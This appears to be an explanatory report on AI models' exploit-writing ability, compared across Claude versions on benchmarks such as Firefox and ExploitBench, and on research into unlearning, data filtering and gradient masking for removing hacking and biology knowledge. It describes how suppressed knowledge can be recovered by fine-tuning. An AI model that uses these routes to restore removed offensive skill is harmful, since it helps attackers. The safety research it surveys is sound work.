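The Firefox test starts later in the process. The model receives crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, found in a since-patched version of the browser, and must turn one into a working exploit. It gets 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash. ExploitBench also starts from known flaws and counts how many of 16 stages the model reaches. CyScenarioBench, a private test by Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent steps.

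| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial progress, of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: complete exploits, of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
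| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, and the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with a flaw doubled. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a company can make a model good at writing exploits while trying to improve its programming. Developers therefore may not be able to avoid the skill simply by not teaching it.

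Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was still much worse at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, the two were within a percentage point of each other at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 earned the top score on more than three times as many targets. The finding scores may be close partly because Anthropic chose starting points where it already knew a crash was possible, so both models may have been near the maximum score. On Firefox, Opus 4.8 turned about 13 percent of its promising attempts into complete exploits, Opus 5 about 60 percent and Mythos 5 about 98 percent.

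The Firefox results are poor evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, although Anthropic takes them, too, as a sign of this. The test gives the model crashes that another model has already found, so partial credit measures the early stages of writing an exploit. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence because the model has to do the searching itself.

Differences in security training may not explain the gap in hacking skill between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, partly attributes Opus 5's weaker results on offensive tasks to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. That explanation requires Mythos 5 to have had the training, but Anthropic denies explicitly training its forerunner, Mythos Preview, for these abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tests. If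 Mythos 5 also went without such training, something else must explain the gap, and size is an obvious candidate. As thezvi notes, Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, though price is only a rough guide to size. Since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are clearly different models, a proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the security tasks.

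Some of the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may be the return of security skill that Anthropic had tried to hold down, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. Anthropic made that effort with Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8, and the effect may have carried over to Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.6, which came before the effort, was no better at exploitation. According to Carlini and colleagues, it had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts in an earlier version of the Firefox test.

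Anthropic also ran all the tests in the table. It designed the OSS-Fuzz test alone and built the Firefox test with Mozilla. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's outer defences, so even a complete exploit in that test would not let an attacker take over an ordinary user's computer.

AISI independently tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed the attack on one network in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview has completed a third simulation, of an industrial control system.

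This result differs from the exploit tests because the tasks are different. Anthropic repeats AISI's explanation that the networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A patient, organised attacker can get a long way into such a network without inventing an exploit for well-defended software. Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits therefore does more to protect a browser than a badly run office network.

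### The attempt to reduce the skill in Opus 4.7

In April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security abilities during training, trying to lower them without affecting its other skills. Anthropic did not describe the method in the announcement. Opus 4.7 was still better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

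CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent on it, about the same as Opus 4.6, whose revised score was 73.8 percent according to gentic.news. The outlet attributes the lack of improvement to a policy choice rather than a limit of the model. It may be right, since better programming should normally raise the score.

But a difference of 0.7 points is small, and the useful comparison would be with an Opus 4.7 trained without the effort. CyberGym is also the wrong test because it measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw, which is much easier than exploiting it, and exploitation was what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview. By July the company had dropped CyberGym because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum.

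At most, the effort kept the skill from growing for one release. Opus 4.7 could still reproduce almost three-quarters of the flaws in a test, so it had hardly lost the ability. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 about six weeks later, and the *System Card* (2026) for that model rates it as somewhat stronger than Opus 4.7 on most security tests when both run without safeguards. Either the company reduced the effort, or general improvement outpaced it.

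### Repairing flaws and exploiting them

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris argues that nobody can remove the capability in question without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. She says this is true of every capable model, including foreign and open-weight ones. Moussouris founded Luta Security, a security company, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Shortly before the government's order in June, Anthropic asked her opinion of an outside paper on a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

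Her argument rests on how defenders work. They find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and they want a model that can do all three. A model cannot deliberately repair a flaw it doesn't recognise. Testing the repair can require even more of an attacker's knowledge, because the tester has to try the attack that the flaw used to allow.

In the parking machine example, a programmer who has fixed the autumn clock error will want to test the fix by pressing the button during the repeated hour to see whether a free ticket comes out. Before the fix, that same test was the exploit, so it makes no sense to suppose that a model could write one but not the other.

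The gap between checking a patch and exploiting a flaw is much wider for a browser. To check a patch, a programmer may only need to show that the input that used to crash the program no longer does. An attacker has to turn the crash into control of the program and then get past further defences. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the barrier that V8 puts around a web page's data. It took full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the standard harness.

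Mythos Preview also sometimes failed to exploit flaws it had found. It discovered one in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but Carlini and colleagues report that it could not produce a working exploit.

Opus 4.6 is the clearest counterexample to a strong version of Moussouris's argument. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs the model had found, and every one was real. In March 2026 Anthropic described the model as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and in internal tests it almost never wrote a working exploit by itself. Such a model could be very useful to defenders but of very little use to an attacker who wanted it to write browser exploits.

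Opus 4.6 was weak at exploits because it was a weaker model, not because anyone had removed anything from it. Later improvements helped both defense and attack, and Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at both finding flaws and exploiting them. To keep the gap, a developer would have to let the model improve at repair while holding back exploitation. The small change in Opus 4.7's CyberGym score is little evidence that Anthropic knows how to do this.

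The gap also depends on the software. In the smart contract test, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75 percent more than the roughly $20 million taken by the next-best model. Its lead was far larger at exploiting browsers, where it succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. A flaw in a smart contract is often a mistake in the rules for paying out money, so a model that understands the mistake is close to being able to exploit it. Moussouris is right that a model needs to recognise flaws in order to repair them. Her argument is strongest for software like smart contracts and weaker for heavily defended programs, where recognising a flaw is only the first step in an attack.

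Some defenders need exploits. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, and a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read may ignore one until somebody proves the flaw is serious. Removing a model's ability to write exploits would hinder these people, though most programmers would miss it far less than the ability to find and fix bugs. Anthropic's access rules for Opus 5 make a similar distinction. Any customer may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but a company that wants to use it for penetration testing has to apply.

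## Removing knowledge from a model already trained

Anthropic did not say how it tried to limit Opus 4.7's security skill, but researchers have published many methods of "unlearning", most of which achieve less than the name suggests. Nearly all of this research deals with facts rather than skills, and much of it uses biology or invented data, so the results apply only partly to hacking.

### What complete removal would mean

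Ideal removal would leave a model indistinguishable from one that had gone through the same training without the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this hypothetical second model the oracle. A model that refuses to discuss a subject, or answers questions about it wrongly, may still contain knowledge that someone could recover. The oracle never learned the subject, so anyone who wanted it to know the subject would have to teach it from the beginning.

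Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition for single facts. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a developer has completely removed this fact, the weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. In symbols:

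I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ stands for the weights, U for the removal procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. When it is zero, even someone who could study every weight would have to guess the year.

The sure way to get an oracle is to discard the finished model and train a new one from random weights, with the unwanted material left out. This requires a whole new training run, and someone first has to find the material among billions of pages. Large companies train new models all the time, so another run is possible, but they would hardly pay for one whenever a new kind of dangerous knowledge worried them. Adjusting the existing weights is far cheaper, and developers use unlearning methods to try to get close to the oracle this way.

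### RMU, a method from 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that most later papers use for comparison. Newer methods score better, but RMU is a good example of what unlearning does to a model.

When a model reads text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network passes a revised list to the next layer. These numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with whatever the model is reading. RMU adjusts the weights so that the activations go wrong on dangerous text and stay as they were on other text. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

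E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

In the first half, x_f is text the model should forget, and h(x_f) is the list of activations the model produces for that text at one chosen layer. The researchers pick a random direction u at the start and keep it fixed, and the number c sets how far along that direction the activations should go. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. E means the average over the text. This half therefore shrinks as dangerous text produces activations closer to c·u, a meaningless point. Li and colleagues found that large, meaningless activations in an early layer make it hard for the later layers to process the text.

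The second half protects the model's other abilities. Here x_r is text the model should still handle well, and h₀(x_r) is the list of activations the original model produces for it. Any drift from those activations makes the total larger, and the number α sets how strongly training penalizes that drift.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands. If a dangerous sentence produces (1, 2) and c·u is (6, 8), the squared distance between them is 5² + 6² = 61, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If that change also moves a harmless sentence's activations from (3, 1) to (3, 3), the second half of the loss adds 4α to the total, so training also adjusts the weights to move those activations back toward (3, 1).

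Li and colleagues collected documents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and selected the passages most relevant to attacks as the security text to forget. They used Wikipedia articles as the text to keep. They changed the weights in only three layers of the network.

### The WMDP test

To measure the result, Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so the experts instead asked about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or that an attacker would need first.

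The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack, from scouting a target to what an intruder does once inside. About two-thirds concern the stage of looking for a flaw and preparing to use it. Some ask the model to interpret code or a captured network message, and others ask what a well-known security tool is for. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent.

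Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They also checked general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

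RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cyber questions from 19 points above guessing to about 3, and lowered its general knowledge score by one point. The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on the same model left its cyber score at 35 percent or higher and lowered its general knowledge score by about seven points or more.

However, RMU also removed much of what the models knew about ordinary computer security, the subject that students and defenders learn, and the MMLU average does not show this loss. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65 to 45 percent, while its score in college computer science barely changed. RMU could separate attack material from computing in general, but not from the rest of security. RMU's developers partly blame their choice of Wikipedia as the text to keep, because it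 gave the method little harmless security writing to protect.

### Hidden or erased?

Li and colleagues themselves raised the main doubt about RMU. They wrote that because it changes only three layers, it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Everything the model had learned from security writing might still be in the layers RMU did not change.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden. When they trained simple detectors to read the right answers from the altered model's activations, the detectors did only slightly better than chance. But knowledge can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that unlearning does not stop people from retraining an open-weight model.

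Deeb and Roger designed a test for knowledge that remains in the weights. They applied an unlearning method to a set of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then trained the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. Learning the date of one event does not teach a model the date of an unrelated one, so a model that had lost the other facts could only have guessed.

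The models did far better than that, recovering at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same extra training. This held for RMU and two other methods, and for historical dates, academic questions and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Deeb and Roger also tested the altered Zephyr-7B that the RMU team had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

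The 88 percent somewhat overstates the recovery, since it includes correct guesses. If the original model answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, 88 percent of that would be about 53 percent. Guessing alone would get 25 percent right, so the model would still have regained 28 of the 35 points that reflect real knowledge, or about four-fifths.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to leave the model usable. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep fell to 25 percent. They could still recover the historical dates, so RMU had badly damaged the model without erasing them.

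The methods did better on facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, taught them to a finished model by fine-tuning, and then tried to remove them. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 percent of its accuracy, and guessing alone would recover at least 25 percent. RMU, the third method, also failed this test. Many studies of unlearning use invented facts like these, so they probably overstate how well the methods work.

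The results on invented birthdays are poor evidence that hacking skill from reinforcement learning would be easy to remove, even though developers also add that skill late in training. An invented birthday is a new fact unconnected to anything else in the model, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens programming and reasoning abilities the model already has.

### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

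Lee and colleagues found why hidden knowledge is so hard to remove, as well as a partial remedy. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They also trained an oracle, a comparison model of the same design, on English alone.

Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs, on Korean as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method could do better on a question-and-answer test. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

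The two copies had the same teacher and behaved the same way, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Nobody can therefore certify removal by looking only at a model's answers.

In practice developers have no oracle to copy, but they can use an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied RMU and two other unlearning methods, then distilled each unlearned model into a new one with random weights. The new models learned the teacher's wanted abilities but not most of its hidden knowledge. They relearned that knowledge much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

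Training a model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that only partly scrambles the old weights:

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × b × random noise

The number *a* sets the fraction of the old model to destroy, and *b* sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then restores the abilities that the noise damaged, with the unlearned model as the teacher. This repair takes more compute as *a* rises.

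At its strongest setting, this procedure matched a model that had never seen the unwanted material, and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to train one from scratch. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training text, because the developer only has to supply some examples of what to forget. For a very large model, 60 percent of a training run is still very expensive. But companies already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning just before that step, when it would add little to the cost.

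The model in the language experiment had 100 million weights, about one-seventieth as many as Zephyr-7B. English and Korean also overlap much less than programming and hacking do. Lee and colleagues report that their procedure also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is a more realistic test but still measures only knowledge.

Another of their experiments is closer to the hacking problem because it involves neighbouring skills. They tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. The better of two methods left the model with 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on multiplication and division. The other, RMU, left it with 62 and 6.8 percent, and distilling the RMU model gave a less robust result.

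Distillation trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one, so the new model can lose only the abilities that the unlearned model no longer shows. If the unlearned model still reads code closely and tests its guesses well, the new model will learn to do the same, and it may also learn much of the hacking skill. Distillation can make a successful removal last, but it can't separate hacking from programming if unlearning has failed to do so.

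### Better scores and the 2026 survey

Scores on the WMDP cyber questions have kept improving. *AGTAO* compares several unlearning methods, again on Zephyr-7B, including the simplest, gradient ascent. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, changing each weight in the direction that makes the model's predictions of that text worse.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college computer science | MMLU, computer security |
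|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 58.1% | 50% | 65% |
| After gradient ascent | 27.3% | 24.7% | 15% | 24% |
| After RMU | 28.2% | 57.1% | 49% | 45% |
| After AGTAO | 25.3% | 58.3% | 51% | 68% |

Gradient ascent lowered the cyber score by wrecking the whole model. AGTAO, the paper's proposed method, lowered it to the level of random guessing and left the computer security score slightly higher than before. AGTAO penalises changes that help the model forget at the expense of what it should keep. It also trains the model against simulated attempts to revive the knowledge by disturbing the model's activations.

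Judging by the reported results, this solves RMU's problem with ordinary security knowledge. But it is a little suspicious that a model can lose all its attack knowledge and still do as well as before in a computer security exam. The removal may be very precise, or the model may have learned to fail on one type of question. Training it on some of the lost facts, as Deeb and Roger did with earlier methods, would help to distinguish between these explanations. The model's resistance to disturbed activations is encouraging but can't replace this test, because retraining changes the weights.

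Other groups report similar progress. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, claim "optimal forgetting" on the cyber questions with negligible loss of general computing knowledge. Their method changes how the model interprets a request, so that the later layers process a request for forbidden knowledge as if it were an ordinary one. Their stated aim is to stop the "harmful expression of knowledge", which is more modest than erasing the knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU on the biology and cyber questions, with slightly better general knowledge, for Zephyr-7B and an even smaller model.

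Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues surveyed the field in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026) and reached a harsher conclusion than these scores suggest. They distinguish suppression, where the model only stops giving the answer; attenuation, where its knowledge weakens; and true forgetting, where it matches a model retrained without the material. None of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Gradient ascent, for instance, does not undo the original training step by step, and it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

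Their review covers gradient ascent and related methods, methods that estimate how individual training examples shaped the weights, and methods that change only selected parts of the model. It does not cover distilling into a fresh model, so its verdict does not contradict Lee and colleagues. The verdict does apply to most of the methods a developer could use cheaply.

### What the questions cannot measure

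Each WMDP question is a short problem with four possible answers, one of which is correct. Someone looking for a new flaw has to search thousands of lines of code without a list of possible answers, and there may be no flaw to find.

Li and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, writing that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of a real attack. They trust low scores more, taking them as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That was a reasonable assumption for the chatbots of early 2024, which mostly helped by giving people information. It is much less safe for a model that can run a program, observe the crash and try again. Such a model could lose all knowledge of what well-known hacking tools do and still detect that a program writes past the end of its memory.

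The choice of test models is an even bigger problem. Even the best models of early 2024 were barely beginners at security work, and Zephyr-7B was much weaker than those. It had some security knowledge but almost no skill at finding flaws, so no experiment on it can show that a method removes that skill. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that researchers have studied how to unlearn capabilities less than how to unlearn facts.

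Even for facts, a set of questions may be too narrow a check. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in models that act as agents, points out that researchers who remove knowledge by changing a model's weights treat answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what remains. The Korean experiment is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

A convincing test would start with a model that already writes working exploits. Researchers would apply the removal method, then measure how many exploits the model could still write and how well it could still find and repair flaws. Finally, they would retrain it and see how quickly the skill returned. The retraining results would be harder to interpret than they were for dates. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover skills such as coding, because nobody can split a skill into two unrelated halves. If a model trained on some hacking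 tasks improves at others, it may have recovered an old skill or learned a new one.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

On WMDP, RMU removed between 82 and 89 percent of the three models' lead over guessing in biology and between 79 and 84 percent in cybersecurity. These scores do not show that cybersecurity is the harder case. The two fields differ in what a developer loses along with the dangerous knowledge.

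In both fields, RMU also damaged the model's knowledge of the nearest harmless subject, introductory virology in one and computer security in the other. Most customers would never notice that a model knew less virology. But programmers use security knowledge whenever they handle passwords, check user input or repair a crash, so a model that knew less about security would write worse software. Li and colleagues warned that unlearning such knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

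Knowledge about software is also easier to rediscover. A model that has lost a fact about a program can often recover it by running the program, whereas recovering a fact about a virus by experiment would require somebody to run a laboratory for the model. If the model has kept its programming skill, it may work out much of what the developer removed. Later training could also restore this knowledge, since Opus 5 became far better at writing exploits without deliberate security training.

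Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning can separate harmful from harmless uses of the same idea. They assembled 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity. They taught models both halves of each pair, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. In one small model, gradient ascent removed the harmless half as thoroughly as the harmful half. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12 for the harmful half and from 0.70 to 0.09 for the harmless half.

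Gradient ascent is a crude method, but none of the four methods separated the two uses as well as a model that had learned only the harmless one. How well they did depended more on the concept and the model than on the method, which suggests that a better method alone may not be enough.

Bair and colleagues got a more hopeful result by switching off attention heads, the components of a network that control which earlier tokens it draws on. In models with 1 to 14 billion weights, switching off as few as five heads lowered performance on a chosen skill by up to 60 percent and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. One of the skills was writing code. So a skill can depend heavily on a few parts of a model, even though the knowledge behind it is spread widely.

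To remove hacking skill, however, a developer would need to find heads that matter for exploits but not for programming. Bair and colleagues looked for heads that matter for writing code in general, and switching those off would hurt a model's ability to write patches as much as attacks. They also found that a model that kept the selected heads but lost most of the others did poorly. Much of the skill must therefore sit elsewhere in the network, where it might survive the loss of the selected heads.

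### Hosted and open-weight models

These failures matter less when users can't access the weights, as with a hosted model, because hidden knowledge is then much harder to recover. Shankar and colleagues think suppression is good enough against casual attempts, but not against someone who searches systematically for a way around it. Imperfect removal can still be useful alongside a safety classifier, because the model may be unable to give a good answer to a dangerous request that the classifier misses.

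Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Li and colleagues point out that the company can apply unlearning again before the customer uses the fine-tuned model. They also propose giving the public the unlearned model while approved security professionals and researchers use the original. This would spare defenders much of the loss, but the company would have to vet those users, and the skill would only be withheld from the public, since the original model would remain on the company's servers.

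Shankar and colleagues say that true forgetting is the minimum meaningful defence against hazardous knowledge in a model. This seems too strict for hosted models, because a partial obstacle can stop some attackers and the company can watch for the rest. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, but they sensibly caution that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it.

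The stricter standard makes sense for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repeat the removal after somebody retrains a copy. Ordinary unlearning therefore offers little protection against anyone with the equipment and patience to retrain the model. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one before release is more promising, because restoring the knowledge would then take downloaders roughly as much work as teaching it to a model that had never learned it.

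People who download the model could still teach it what was removed. Even the oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment began to learn Korean once it had Korean text to train on, and the text about hacking is public. Downloaders may not even need to retrain the model if they can supply the missing facts through a search tool or in the prompt. Retraining it to write exploits would take more, including practice tasks and a lot of computing power. Few attackers would do that if they could download another company's model that had never lost the skill.

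## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted material. A developer training a new model can instead try to remove that material from the training text beforehand. This is called data filtering, and it is the main form of omission. Several large companies have mentioned doing it, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that none had given precise details of what it filtered, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who trained much smaller models, usually filtering out material on biology or medicine.

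### How filtering works and what its mistakes cost

The developer first decides what counts as dangerous, usually by collecting examples that experts have labelled. A program then screens every document in the training text and discards those that resemble the examples. The developer trains the model on what is left, often adding other text to keep the total the same, and then tests whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and whether it does as well on everything else as a model trained on the full text. A fair comparison takes at least two training runs, which is partly why the published experiments use small models.

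A filter can let dangerous documents through or discard harmless ones. The model learns from the dangerous documents that remain, and larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something. Discarding harmless documents removes ordinary knowledge from the training data. Making the same filter stricter lets fewer dangerous documents through but discards more harmless ones.

According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built to recognise dangerous biology catches 98 percent of dangerous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are dangerous. If 10,000 of a million documents were dangerous, a filter with those rates would remove 9,800 of them and miss 200, and it would also discard about 12,500 harmless documents.

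### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published their experiment in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came in a final stage with a larger share of instructional and specialist text.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches the training text for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents separates the flagged documents that concern dangerous biology from those that merely use some of its vocabulary.

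In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keywords had caught. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from the final stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 percent there. Running the classifier took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

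O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that came with RMU. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but kept more of the knowledge than models treated with circuit breaking. That method scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text, much as RMU does. Filtering caused no apparent loss in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

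The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could resist. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking quickly, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of biology. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

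The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the threat-related documents with errors and mixed the rewritten versions into the final stage of training. This did not help, and the model's score on the dangerous questions often went up. They suspect that even wrong biology made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

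O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific and engineering facts, which a model can get only from a small part of its training text. They suggest it works less well for propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

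Hacking skill doesn't fit neatly into either category. It draws on precise knowledge, but the results for Opus 5 suggest that much of it comes from ordinary programming skill. Documents that teach programming make up a very large part of the training text.

### Filtering single tokens

A model can learn a subject from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from occasional French sentences quoted on English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard each such page in full. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the unwanted tokens.

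Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine in one sentence and to computer security in the next. Training skips the error calculation for marked tokens, so the weights never adjust towards predicting them. A stricter variant also replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder, so the model does not receive it as input either.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, its closest neighbour. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as wasted computing:

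slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with the stricter variant and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and did as well as before in other subjects.

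A model learns quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a moderate gap in performance can correspond to a very large gap in computing. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore does not mean that the model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine. The exam results are good, and they are easier to interpret.

Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and token filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few more errors. They could compensate by removing more text. This somewhat reduces a model's general performance, but a large enough model can relearn the harmless subjects from what remains. They also warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

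A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones.

### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

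Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking, which they published in December 2025, for developers who cannot label their text reliably. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject before training begins. What happens next depends on the label:

| Text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | On | Only the reserved ones |
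| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |
| Labelled safe | Off | All except the reserved ones |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights for safe text, so the model learns to process that text without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes the knowledge they hold.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on mislabelled text by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. In one experiment they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. A model trained on filtered data, by contrast, learns from all the text the filter misses.

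The method tolerates missing labels because the labelled Spanish teaches the reserved weights to handle Spanish. The model then relies on those weights to process unlabelled Spanish too, so training on it mostly adjusts them, and deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. Less knowledge of Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

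Shilov and colleagues then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with two filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model, but masking took 5 or 6 percent more computing than ordinary training to reach that level.

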